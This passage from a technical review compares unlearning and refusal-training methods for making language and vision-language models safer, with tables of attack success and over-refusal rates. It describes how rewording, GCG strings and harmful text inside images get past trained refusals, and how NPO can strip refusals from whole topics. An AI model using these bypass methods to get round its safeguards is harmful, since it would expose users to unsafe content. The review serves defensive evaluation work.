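where a, b and c are weights that the developer chooses. The extra term cut the failure rate on harmless questions from 100 per cent to between 28 and 31 per cent for all four methods in the smaller model. It also raised gradient difference's benchmark average from 26.1 to 50.7. For "PO", the ASR on new questions barely moved, from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

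Decoupling needs extra data. Its set has 9,600 examples, as many as the forget set, and people had to screen the images by hand. It also makes the models somewhat less safe, which the averages partly hide. With the drift penalty, decoupling raised the ASR on new hate-speech questions from 7.3 to 21.1 per cent, and on the training questions from 16.2 to 32.6. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it raised the ASR for "PO" on new questions from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. The balance of the weights also matters. When the researchers tripled the weight on the forget set and cut the other two to a third, gradient difference again failed every harmless question.

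A failure rate of zero may be the wrong target, although Chen, Deng and colleagues regard the remaining failures as an unsolved problem. Some forget-set questions are harmful with any picture. One of their sample questions asks how to film someone covertly with the gadget in the image, and refusing is reasonable even if the gadget is an ordinary phone. Such questions may help explain why the failure rate on privacy questions stayed at about 60 per cent.

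A badly damaged model can also have a low failure rate. The model trained with gradient ascent and decoupling failed only 28.5 per cent of the harmless questions, about as few as with the other methods. But it scored only 2.0 out of 100 for usefulness, because it had learned to answer the decoupling questions and could do little else.

### What a change of wording reveals

Refusal training does well on SafeEraser, where the test questions are much like the training questions. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested what happens when the wording changes, using LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned on VLGuard, a dataset of images with harmful and harmless questions. More than 80 per cent of the harmless questions in VLGuard's training data begin with "what", while "share" occurs only in harmful ones. A model can therefore use the first word to predict fairly well whether to refuse,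 without considering what the question is about.

To test whether models did this, the researchers rewrote harmful questions to begin with "What" and harmless ones to begin with "Share", as in "Share the drink type in the image". They compared two versions of refusal training against NPO and RMU, which scrambles internal activations. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were as follows.

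| Method | ASR, original wording | ASR, reworded | Over-refusal, original wording | Over-refusal, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.25 | 90.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Refusal training, mixed | 0.23 | 54.98 | 4.48 | 91.76 |
| Refusal training, post hoc | 0.23 | 46.83 | 2.69 | 90.83 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 12.92 | 2.51 | 11.69 |
| RMU | 1.29 | 10.18 | 1.25 | 7.56 |

With the original wording, refusal training looks safest. After a small change to the wording, the mixed version gives unsafe answers to more than half of the harmful questions and refuses nine out of ten harmless ones. NPO also gets worse on both measures, but by much less.

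The first word does seem to be responsible. Paraphrases that didn't begin with "What" had little effect on the refusal-trained model, and hiding "What" from it made refusals much more likely. NPO gives the model no examples of refusals, so it has less chance to learn a link between particular words and refusing.

The table exaggerates the effect of rewording, because the reworded ASR allows three attempts per question and counts a success if any of them works, while the original-wording ASR allows only one. With a single reworded attempt, the ASR was 24.66 per cent for mixed refusal training and 6.99 per cent for NPO. NPO's rate is still much lower, and it is only 4.5 percentage points higher than with the original wording. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that the judge will wrongly report a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of a judge that wrongly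 flags 1 per cent of failed attempts, which would report success on about 39.5 per cent of goals after 50 failed tries at each. With three tries the figure is about 3 per cent, which is tolerable here but not negligible for a model whose true rate is close to zero.

The test's design also puts refusal training at a disadvantage. Chen, Yao and colleagues chose "What" and "Share" because of a pattern in the refusal-training data. Nobody searched as carefully for NPO's weak points. They did try a weak attack using GCG, the automated search for strings that break through refusals. They optimised the string on the original model, for a single question about a bomb, and the NPO model's ASR rose only to 3.87 per cent. On SPA-VL, another safety dataset, NPO's advantage was smaller. After rewording, its ASR rose from 18.49 to 24.15 per cent, while that of mixed refusal training rose from 14.34 to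 37.73 per cent.

Their version of NPO is also unusual because its forget set contains harmful questions without answers, so training lowers the probability of the question itself. They also found that unlearning losses often destabilised vision-language models or made them collapse, so they added ordinary fine-tuning on harmless examples to prevent this. Their results therefore come from a particular combination of losses, and a developer who uses NPO on harmful answers may get different results.

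### Whether an irrelevant reply counts as success

Chen, Yao and colleagues sorted replies to harmful questions into unsafe answers, irrelevant answers and refusals. The percentages below are for the original wording and the same models.

| Method | Unsafe | Irrelevant | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.25 | 30.09 | 5.66 |
| Refusal training, mixed | 0.23 | 0 | 99.77 |
| NPO | 2.49 | 46.42 | 51.09 |
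| RMU | 1.29 | 93.96 | 4.75 |

Nearly half of the NPO model's replies were irrelevant, but the original model already gave irrelevant replies 30 per cent of the time. Refusals rose more, from about 6 to 51 per cent, although the forget set contained none. Refusals may have been among the original model's most likely responses after the unsafe ones.

"Irrelevant" is a loose category here. The judge's instructions define a relevant answer as detailed, well organised and responsive to the question and the picture, and an irrelevant one as vague, badly written or nonsensical. They don't mention harm, so clumsy but usable directions for a harmful act might count as safe, and a clear explanation of why the act is wrong might count as unsafe.

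The judge also assessed only replies that were not refusals, about 49 per cent of the NPO model's replies and almost none of the refusal-trained models'. Mislabelling 5 per cent of the NPO model's harmless replies as relevant would alone produce an ASR of about 2.3 per cent, close to the reported 2.49, so refusal training's small lead on the original wording may not be real.

An irrelevant reply is enough if the only aim is to keep harmful information from users and someone has checked that the reply is harmless. It is still a poor reply, because the user can't tell whether the model has declined or misunderstood, and may ask again. It also gives no help to someone who asks about suicide.

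Irrelevant replies may also be a sign of wider damage. *Safety Mirage* counts only refusals in its over-refusal rate, so a model that answered harmless questions with irrelevant text would score well. On general benchmarks, NPO lowered accuracy only slightly, from 78.53 to 77.34 per cent on VQAv2, a test of questions about pictures, and from 69.51 to 68.02 per cent on ScienceQA. These results rule out a general breakdown, but the model could still fail on harmless questions about subjects close to the harmful ones. It seems best to count irrelevant replies as safe but not useful, and to report their share separately.

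### Over-refusal in text models

NPO's over-refusal was low in *Safety Mirage* but not in a study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* trained three text-only models with several safety methods and measured over-refusal on three collections of harmless requests that look harmful. The averages, in per cent, were as follows.

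| Model | ASR, original | ASR, NPO | ASR, DPO | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, NPO | Over-refusal, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 5.3 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 40.3 | 89.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 15.1 | 55.1 | 56.8 |

NPO made all three models much safer but much less useful on these requests. DPO also sharply increased over-refusal, though in Llama-3 the increase was far smaller than NPO's.

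*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduced Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate from 34.0 to 10.6 per cent, but the model's compliance with one set of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks also fell, from 92 to 43.2 per cent. In Mistral-7B, compliance with the same requests fell from 100 to 70 per cent. The two groups drew their training data from the same three collections, so their results are not fully independent.

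The choice of test questions probably explains much of the contrast with *Safety Mirage*. A question about the drink in a picture is clearly harmless, even when it begins with "Share", whereas the text benchmarks deliberately use borderline cases. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using a model's internal states, and the classifiers gave similar results for harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes. Training that changes how a model handles harmful prompts is therefore likely to affect the look-alikes too.

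Another proposed method scrambles the model's internal states and gives less weight to harmful examples that resemble the harmless look-alikes. In Llama-3 it reduced over-refusal to 25.4 per cent, below the original model's rate, with an attack success rate of 8.6 per cent. The method does not use a preference loss, and none of these studies combined its weighting with NPO, but the combination would be easy to try.

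General ability scores are a poor guide to over-refusal. In Yousefpour and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3 stopped answering about half of the harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, but its average over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding fell only from 67.1 to 66.7. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* likewise treats over-refusal as a better sign of damage from safety training than scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. General tests are still useful for detecting lost ability, as when Mistral's average fell from 59.2 to 53.9 in Yousefpour and colleagues' experiment.

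Papers often combine these measures into a single score, and the choice of score can change whether a method appears to help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues average the ASR and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better, and NPO worsened Mistral-7B's score from 29.8 to 36.8. Yousefpour and colleagues average safety, compliance with harmless requests and general ability, so higher is better, and NPO improved the same starting model's score from 63.8 to 74.5. The papers used different tests as well as different formulas, but both scores also depend on an arbitrary choice of weights. Averaging ASR and over-refusal could also give a perfect score of zero to a model that wrote only gibberish, if the judge of over-refusal looked only for refusals.

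### Effects on topics outside the forget set

Over-refusal is one way training can affect more than its target. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found another by using NPO to remove refusals instead of unsafe answers. Some products, such as medical chatbots, need a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. The researchers therefore put a model's own refusals on one topic into the forget set to make them less likely, hoping to leave refusals on other topics unchanged.

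The topics were cybersecurity and physical safety, and the models were Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. Targeting cybersecurity in Mistral cut refusals on that topic from 67 to 6 per cent. The only large side effect was on physical safety, where refusals fell from 94 to 64 per cent. Targeting physical safety had much broader effects. The table gives Mistral's refusal rates in per cent and its MMLU score.

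| Topic | Before | After NPO | After NPO with a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 96.5 | 94.0 |
| MMLU score | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 |

Cybersecurity refusals fell to a lower level than refusals on the target topic. The bias figure is the share of unbiased answers to questions that invite a prejudiced guess, such as which of two people of different religions planted a bomb. After training, the model gave biased answers to about 60 per cent of these questions.

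MMLU scores did not reveal any of this, partly because the researchers chose a saved copy of the model whose score on part of MMLU had fallen by less than 3 per cent. In Qwen, the same intervention cut cybersecurity refusals from 93 to 13 per cent and left the MMLU score almost unchanged.

The retain set contained refusals on the other topics and ordinary harmless examples. In Mistral, it restored cybersecurity completely but the other affected topics only partly. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers caused similar side effects, so the spread isn't specific to NPO. In Mistral, though, the same kind of retain set repaired the side effects of fine-tuning more fully, bringing the bias topic back to 96 per cent.

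Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that the spread results from overlap between the model's representations of different topics. In an early layer of Mistral, the representation of physical safety was similar to those of all the other topics, whereas the representation of cybersecurity was similar mainly to that of physical safety. This matches the pattern of side effects, but it is only a correlation, and two target topics are too few to test the explanation well.

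The study used NPO to remove refusals rather than harmful answers, so its numbers don't carry over to safety training. It does show that NPO's effects can extend well beyond the examples in the forget set. This is partly welcome in safety training, because no forget set covers every harmful request. But the effects could also extend to harmless requests, as they apparently did in the text models that refused so many requests that only looked harmful.

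One failed run also shows how narrowly NPO can work. When Mushtaq and colleagues used low-rank training on Qwen, the model began refusing in computer code instead of ordinary sentences. Asked whether to walk off the side of an apartment block, it wrote a short function that returned "False". Asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" page. NPO had made the usual wording of a refusal unlikely, but the model still refused in another form. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would not have detected these refusals. A developer removing harmful answers faces the same risk, because harmful instructions can also reappear in another format.

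### A minimum set of checks

Each check in the table below should use the same prompts and the same number of attempts for the original and the trained model. This comparison is needed because the original model may already give irrelevant replies or refuse harmless requests. Each check should also use enough prompts to detect rare unsafe answers. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 harmful prompts, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be about 1 per cent. If there are only 30 prompts for each kind of harm, the rate for any one kind could be nearly 10 per cent.

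Zhang, Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a convenient way to generate harmless questions close to the harmful ones. They gave it each harmful question and its answer, and asked for a harmless question that draws on similar knowledge. For a guide to writing malware, it might write a question about how antivirus software recognises malware.

| Check | What to record | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
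| New harmful prompts, of kinds inside and outside the forget set | Shares of unsafe, refused, irrelevant and broken replies, for each kind of harm | Memorised prompts, gaps in the forget set, and a broken model that passes as safe |
| The same prompts reworded, including requests for other formats such as code | ASR for one attempt and for several | Safety that depends on particular words |
| Harmless look-alikes, and forget-set wording with a harmless subject or picture | Share of useful replies | Over-refusal, and irrelevant replies that a refusal count would miss |
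| Harmless questions that draw on knowledge close to the harmful answers | Share of correct replies | Loss of related knowledge |
| General tests unlike the retain set | Score on each test | Damage that training on the retain set conceals |
| Harmful prompts on topics that the training did not target | Unsafe answers and refusals on each topic | Weakened safeguards elsewhere |
| A sample of the judge's verdicts, read by people | Error rate for each method | A ranking that comes from the judge's mistakes |
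| Further fine-tuning, if others will have access to the weights | ASR afterwards | Suppressed behaviour that returns |

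## Testing whether the effect reaches images and speech

Harmful pictures are harder to collect than harmful text, and training on them takes longer. A developer of a vision-language model could avoid both problems if training on text alone also changed how the model responds to pictures. There is good reason to expect this, because the same language model writes the answer in both cases. If training makes it unlikely to write instructions for a bomb when the request is in text, it should also be unlikely to write them when the request is in a picture.

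The weakness in this argument is that gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of an answer to a particular prompt, and a picture is a different prompt. The vectors that represent the picture need not resemble those of any words, so the language model may process them partly through separate computations that training on text hardly affects.

As in the linear classifier, the effect of a training step on another input should depend on the dot product of the two inputs' internal states. Suppose the cookery assistant's internal state for "My sponge cake sank, why?" has length 1, and a photograph of the cake produces a state whose dot product with it is 0.8. A training step on the typed question then lowers the insult's score for the photograph by 80 per cent as much as for the question. The model may also behave less safely with pictures to begin with, because training a text model to accept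 images can weaken its refusals.

### Three ways to join images and text

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, compare three open models that connect the image encoder to the language model differently:

- **Projection (LLaVA-1.5).** A small two-layer network converts the encoder's vectors into the form of word vectors. The language model then processes them as several hundred extra tokens alongside the text.
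- **Query bottleneck (InstructBLIP).** A module called a Q-Former has 32 learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole picture. The language model receives only 32 vectors, however detailed the picture is.
- **Cross-attention (IDEFICS).** The picture does not join the sequence of tokens. Extra layers throughout the language model let the text draw on features of the picture, and a learned gate controls how much of the result to add.

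Balaji and colleagues argue that projection lets the language model develop separate processing for image tokens, while the other two designs tie images and text more closely. That closer tie is plausible for the bottleneck but less obvious for IDEFICS, whose extra layers serve only images and could also allow separate processing.

### Gradient ascent on text alone

Most evidence on transfer comes from gradient ascent. In *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) trained only the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Their loss follows the three-part recipe of 2023 but replaces the unrelated answer with a refusal. The gradient ascent term has a weight of 0.5, and the refusal and drift terms each have a weight of 1.

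They tested the models on two sets of image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces hides the harmful part of a request in a picture and keeps the typed part harmless, and miniJailBreakV mixes attacks from several sources. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against LLaVA-1.5, as classified by Llama Guard.

| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Training time, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
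| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | – |
| Gradient ascent on text | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Gradient ascent on FigStep pictures | 28.5 | 21.0 | 14.7 |
| Refusal training on FigStep pictures | 61.1 | 38.2 | 13.7 |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV pictures | 7.9 | 6.8 | 14.3 |

Text-only training worked even better on LLaVA-1.6, with rates of about 2 per cent on both tests. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed in either model. However, a model trained to predict human preferences gave somewhat lower scores than before to LLaVA-1.5's longer answers to harmless picture questions.

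This is strong evidence that training on text can reduce unsafe answers to pictures, but much weaker evidence for the paper's other conclusion, that multimodal data offer no benefit. FigStep is a small collection of pictures that contain harmful requests as written text, whereas the text-only run used the much broader PKU-SafeRLHF. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves attribute the poor multimodal result to FigStep's limited coverage. On Jailbreak in Pieces, refusal training with the more varied JailBreakV pictures came close to text-only training. No run combined the text and picture data, so the experiment did not measure how much adding pictures to a good text set would help.

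The gap is also smaller when people judge the answers. In an appendix to the preprint, Chakraborty and colleagues report that volunteers judged 7.7 per cent of answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful after text-only training and 16.2 per cent after gradient ascent on FigStep, compared with 92 per cent for the original model. On FigStep, the rates were 5.7 per cent for the text-trained model and 4.6 per cent for the model trained on FigStep's pictures. Each volunteer read only 252 answers across all models and tests, so this last difference means little.

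The results also don't show which part of the loss produced the effect on images. The refusal term may have caused much of it, but the published comparison doesn't include text-only refusal training, which would test this. For the same reason, it's uncertain whether the result would extend to NPO, which would replace only the gradient-ascent term.

### Transfer in both directions

Balaji and colleagues used the same three-part loss on all three designs and tested transfer between text and images in both directions. To test transfer from text to images, they trained on 1,500 harmful text examples and tested on 500 FigStep pictures. To test transfer from images to text, they trained on 1,500 jailbreaks that include pictures and tested on 72 typed prompts about 12 of the same harmful topics. Again, they trained only the language model.

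They measured success by using a newer version of Llama Guard to classify each answer as safe or unsafe and, separately, by running a simple search for any of 28 refusal phrases. The results below are in per cent.

| Direction and model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | No refusal phrase, before | No refusal phrase, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, LLaVA | 33.8 | 0.4 | 85.6 | 0.9 |
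| Text to image, InstructBLIP | 12.4 | 0.0 | 96.6 | 4.4 |
| Text to image, IDEFICS | 0.3 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 0.0 |
| Image to text, LLaVA | 36.1 | 13.9 | 73.6 | 40.3 |
| Image to text, InstructBLIP | 15.3 | 2.8 | 95.2 | 3.1 |
| Image to text, IDEFICS | 31.9 | 9.7 | 100 | 31.9 |

Training on text changed the responses to these pictures almost completely. The classifier found almost nothing unsafe in IDEFICS's responses even before training, so its figures for this model add little evidence, but the sharp rise in refusals suggests that the training affected this model too.

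Training on pictures carried over to text less well than the reverse, especially in LLaVA, but the two tests are not equivalent. FigStep pictures contain written requests, which probably makes them an easy case for transfer from text. The typed prompts range from a request for bomb-making instructions to a question about the materials used for controlled demolition in mines. A useful answer to the mining question may be harmless, so a missing refusal is not necessarily a failure.

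The ranking of the designs is also uncertain. In a second experiment with the same kind of training, the unsafe rate on typed prompts was 1.4 per cent for IDEFICS, compared with 9.7 in the first, and 16.7 per cent for LLaVA, compared with 13.9. LLaVA did worst both times, but the order of the other two reversed. Each design was represented by only one model, and the results differed widely between runs, so a developer can't infer much from the design alone and has to test the model.

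In the second experiment, training only the image encoder or only the connecting module did not reduce unsafe answers to typed prompts in any model. For LLaVA, this was almost inevitable, since a typed prompt does not pass through either part. Training only the language model reduced LLaVA's unsafe answers to the picture attacks too, from 51.1 to 1.9 per cent, so a developer can probably leave the image encoder as it is.

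Balaji and colleagues then compared each model's internal representations before and after training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. After text training, LLaVA's representations of harmful pictures still scored 0.95, although the share of answers without a refusal phrase had fallen from 86 to 1 per cent. They conclude that training moved a decision boundary near the model's output and left its representations of the pictures largely intact, which is suppression as this reference uses the term.

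### Written requests inside pictures

The text-trained models appeared less safe in a further test. Balaji and colleagues produced 90 new pictures of harmful text in 11 styles, including role play, foreign languages, altered spelling and encoded text. Llama Guard classified 16.3 per cent of LLaVA's answers as unsafe, 19.2 per cent of InstructBLIP's and 39.4 per cent of IDEFICS's. Between 58 and 69 per cent of answers contained no refusal phrase.

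They describe these figures as the recovery of behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. But they give no results for the original models on the same pictures, so the size of the remaining effect is unknown. They also give no results for typed versions of the 90 requests. The same models almost always refused the written requests in FigStep pictures, so the new failures may come from the unfamiliar wording as much as from the use of pictures. Typing the requests would help to separate the two causes.

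Their remedy, CrossInf, trains only the parts of the language model that seem to matter for both kinds of input. It divides the model into blocks, such as the query weights in layer 15, and gives each block a score:

score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of |gᵢ C⁻¹ hⱼ|

Here hⱼ is a summary of the gradient in that block on forget example j, gᵢ is the same summary for example i in a probe set of the other kind of input, and C adjusts for the usual size of the forget-set gradients. Training then changes only the highest-scoring half of the blocks in LLaVA and the highest-scoring 30 per cent in the other two models. The probe set can be small, and the measurements used 50 examples. Scoring added 4 to 9 per cent to the training time.

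Each gradient summary contains two magnitudes and no direction. The score can therefore identify blocks where both kinds of input produce large gradients, but it can't predict whether an update that suppresses harmful answers to one kind will also suppress them for the other. Balaji and colleagues rely on experiments to show that it does.

By the classifier's count, the remedy cut the unsafe rate in the image-to-text test from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent in LLaVA and to zero in the other two models. On the 90 pictures, the rate fell to zero in all three. The results were less encouraging when measured by refusal phrases. The proportion of LLaVA's answers to typed prompts without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3 to 43.1 per cent. On the 90 pictures, with the same share of blocks as in the main test, the proportion without a refusal phrase fell from 69.2 to 62.5 per cent in LLaVA and from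 64.4 to 22.1 in IDEFICS, but rose from 57.7 to 63.5 in InstructBLIP. The paper highlights larger improvements, which come from choosing a different share of blocks for each model on this test.

Some of the answers that weren't refusals were broken. When asked how to build a bomb, LLaVA repeated seven times that it didn't know but that the answer was probably on the internet. When asked which household chemicals make a poison, it repeated the question. Such answers are safe, but they are a sign of a damaged model rather than one that has learned to refuse.

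A human check casts more doubt on the zeros. Three people independently read the same 175 answers without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the automated ones. Llama Guard had missed 49 per cent of the 83 answers that the readers judged unsafe. Among the unsafe answers produced after unlearning, it had missed 74 per cent, often because the model had complied only in part. The 74 per cent figure is imprecise because it rests on only some of the 83 answers. Still, if 5 of the 72 answers were unsafe and a classifier missed each independently at that rate, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of missing all five.

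Human raters confirmed that unlearning had helped, since the share of answers they judged unsafe fell by 36 percentage points. The text-to-image result on FigStep is also fairly reliable, because almost every answer contained a refusal phrase. The figures of 13.9 per cent for LLaVA and 9.7 per cent for IDEFICS are probably too low.

All of these results come from gradient ascent. Balaji and colleagues note that preference optimisation may transfer differently, and leave it for future work.

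### NPO with pictures, captions and both

In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied NPO to image-text and text-only versions of the harmful picture questions in VLGuard. Each image-text example contains the original picture, question and unsafe answer. The text-only version replaces the picture with a one-sentence caption written by another model. The study did not test whether a general text set transfers to pictures.

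An image-only example pairs the picture and a generic prompt with a longer caption as the answer. Applying NPO to it makes an accurate description of the picture less likely, which is a different aim from suppressing an unsafe answer, so poor results for this version are weak evidence about the value of pictures.

The test used pictures with questions, the original kind of input. Another model judged the answers, and the main measure is the share of unsafe questions that the trained model refused or answered irrelevantly. The last two columns cover harmless questions, and the similarity column gives the share of answers that match a reference answer. All figures are percentages for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters.

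| Forget set | Unsafe questions refused or answered irrelevantly | Harmless questions refused or answered irrelevantly | Harmless answers similar to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7 | 10.6 | 66.3 |
| 1,000 image-text | 35.3 | 15.9 | 65.4 |
| 341 image-only | 35.5 | 21.5 | 63.3 |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| 500 image-text and 500 text-only | 46.6 | 16.8 | 64.9 |
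| 500 image-text and 1,000 text-only | 97.5 | 35.1 | 54.8 |

Captions suppressed unsafe answers to pictures more than the pictures themselves did. This also held when the sets were the same size, with 341 examples giving 47.6 per cent for text only and 32.6 per cent for image-text pairs. Harmful wording in the questions does not fully explain the result, because more than 70 per cent of the unsafe examples combine a harmless question with an unsafe picture, whose unsafe content the caption puts into words.

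The success of the largest mixture is harder to interpret because it used 1,500 examples, while the runs with one kind of input used at most 1,000. Each run went through its data once, one example at a time, so the larger set also meant more training steps. With 1,000 examples in total, an even mixture suppressed fewer unsafe answers than text alone but did less damage to harmless ones.

The amount of training may matter a good deal here. In the published tables for LLaVA on VLGuard, the main measure is either below 70 per cent or above 94. That suggests the model changes abruptly after enough training, and the extra 500 examples may simply have taken it past that point. In *Safety Mirage*, NPO with pictures left only about 2.5 per cent of answers unsafe on the same dataset and model, so the 35.3 per cent here is not the best that training with pictures can achieve.

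A second dataset, of internet memes about COVID-19, provides better evidence for mixing. The researchers first trained the models to classify the memes as not harmful, somewhat harmful or very harmful, then used NPO to make them forget one cluster. Accuracy on that cluster was 71.4 per cent after training on 250 text-only examples and 81.0 per cent after 250 image-text examples, but only 22.7 per cent after a mixture of 50 image-text and 150 text-only examples. The mixture worked far better with fewer examples, although it also lowered accuracy on other memes. However, the test measured whether the models forgot how to classify memes, not whether they stopped giving unsafe answers. Another mixture reduced accuracy on the cluster to 0.7 per cent, far below what guessing would usually give, so the model had learned to avoid the correct label.

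### Choosing a form for each example

Yao, Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to decide which examples to convert into text. Their method, ModRoute, calculates how strongly the loss on each example depends on the pixels:

score = average over all pixel values v of |∂loss/∂v|

The method converts the examples with the highest scores into captions with questions and keeps the pictures in the rest. A high score is meant to mark an example that would put heavy pressure on the model's visual processing, which a caption avoids. The method recalculates the scores as the model changes and applies the same rule to the retain set.

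To compare methods, they combine three measures:

overall score = 0.6 × U + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × (1 − H)

U is the share of unsafe questions that the model refuses or answers irrelevantly, H is the same share for harmless questions, and S is the share of harmless answers that match the reference. The table gives these three measures as percentages and the overall score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | U | H | S | Overall score |
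|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.7 | 10.6 | 66.3 | 0.484 |
| NPO, image-text only | 46.0 | 33.5 | 57.5 | 0.524 |
| RMU, image-text only | 46.4 | 33.5 | 59.5 | 0.530 |
| Gradient difference, image-text only | 69.0 | 58.0 | 33.5 | 0.565 |
| NPO, random half converted | 49.0 | 17.9 | 61.6 | 0.581 |
| NPO, half converted by ModRoute | 97.6 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 0.847 |
| NPO, random three quarters converted | 96.1 | 31.4 | 56.1 | 0.826 |
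| NPO, all converted | 46.3 | 19.4 | 68.2 | 0.575 |

Gradient difference outscored plain NPO, which weakens the case for NPO as the better default. It suppressed more unsafe answers but failed on 58 per cent of harmless questions. Its lead also depends on the weights. If U counted for half of the total instead of 60 per cent, NPO would lead by 0.540 to 0.534. Neither result would satisfy a developer who wanted a model that was both safe and useful.

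Some figures in this table differ from those for similar settings in the mixing experiment. With text only, the main measure was 46.3 per cent here, compared with 58.8 per cent in the mixing experiment. That experiment changed the form of only the forget set, whereas this one also converted the retain set to text. The retain loss therefore directly protects ordinary answers to captions, which probably counteracts some of the forgetting and would also explain why fewer harmless questions failed.

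That can't explain the difference between 35.3 and 46.0 per cent for NPO on image-text pairs, because neither run converted anything. The difference may be due to the number of examples or to chance. The overall scores are closer than the separate measures suggest: 0.511 by the formula for the run in the mixing experiment, and an average of 0.520 (standard deviation 0.011) for five runs with different random seeds in the routing experiment.

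With half of the examples converted, ModRoute averaged 0.814 over five seeds and random selection averaged 0.563, so the choice of examples mattered. But the fixed mixture of 500 image-text and 1,000 text-only examples scores 0.824 by the same formula, without routing. A developer could try a simple mixture first and add routing only if routing scores higher on the same number of examples.

Including text also helped models other than LLaVA. On image-text pairs alone, NPO made InternVL3-8B refuse or give irrelevant answers to nearly all harmless questions. With half of the examples converted by ModRoute, its overall score averaged 0.901. Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model, needed less help. With ModRoute, it reached 97.8 per cent on its main measure and failed on only 2.3 per cent of harmless questions. Random selection did almost as well, at 95.7 and 1.8 per cent.

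As in *Safety Mirage*, "irrelevant" includes nonsense, so a figure of 97 per cent does not mean that the model refuses properly.

### Why other studies favour training on both

*CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark for forgetting fictitious people across text and pictures, finds multimodal unlearning harder than earlier work had suggested and contrasts this with Chakraborty and colleagues' claim that text-only training is enough. According to Balaji and colleagues' summary of the paper, well-designed training on text and pictures together outperformed training on either alone.

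The studies set different tasks. To forget a person, a model has to lose the link between the person's face and name as well as facts stated in text. Text about the person may never involve the face, so text-only training is unlikely to break that link. A harmful answer is text whether the prompt is text or an image, so training on text alone can make it less likely. The comparisons also differ, since *CLEAR* examines joint training while Chakraborty and colleagues compared a broad text set with a narrow image set.

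Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, found that which unlearning method works better can depend on the test, even for a single task. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 on a benchmark of 500 fictitious profiles with faces. Text-only unlearning worked better when the test asked for free answers or missing words, while training with pictures worked better on multiple-choice questions that included a picture.

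The kind of question seems to explain the mixed results better than Balaji and colleagues' account, which is that *CLEAR* varies the form of the data while MLLMU-Bench keeps it fixed and varies the algorithm. Liu, Dou and colleagues describe MLLMU-Bench as varying the form of the data too, with one setting that uses text and pictures for unlearning and another that uses only text.

MLLMU-Bench also tested NPO. Gradient ascent and gradient difference usually caused more forgetting. NPO rarely came first on either forgetting or general ability, but it avoided severe damage. The benchmark's version of NPO used an unusual reference model, trained only on the profiles to be kept. At the start, the model being trained gives the private answers a higher probability than this reference does, so r is above 1 and NPO's weight is between 1 and 2. The weight falls to 1 when the two models agree. A developer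 removing unsafe behaviour has no such reference model, so these results may not carry over to ordinary NPO.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues also tried NPO on fictitious faces. The original model recalled 90 per cent of the information it was supposed to forget. Recall was 68 per cent after training with pictures only, 65 per cent with text only and 30 per cent when ModRoute converted a quarter of the examples. In the ModRoute run, recall of the information to be kept fell from 93 to 65 per cent. Mixed training therefore seems worth trying even when the target is visual, but it can also remove much of the information the model should keep.

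To remove unsafe answers, a broad set of text examples is a sensible starting point. Adding captions of harmful pictures, and some of the pictures themselves, can cover requests whose harm is visible only in the image. For a vision-language model, the 500 harmful prompts in the illustrative run above would need such additions, and the test set would need pictures even if the training set had none.

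### Spoken questions

Many speech systems are built similarly, with an encoder that turns sound into vectors for a language model. The argument for transfer therefore also applies to them, but the available evidence is narrower. Liu (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, both trained and tested on speech, and the task was to forget private facts, not to stop unsafe answers.

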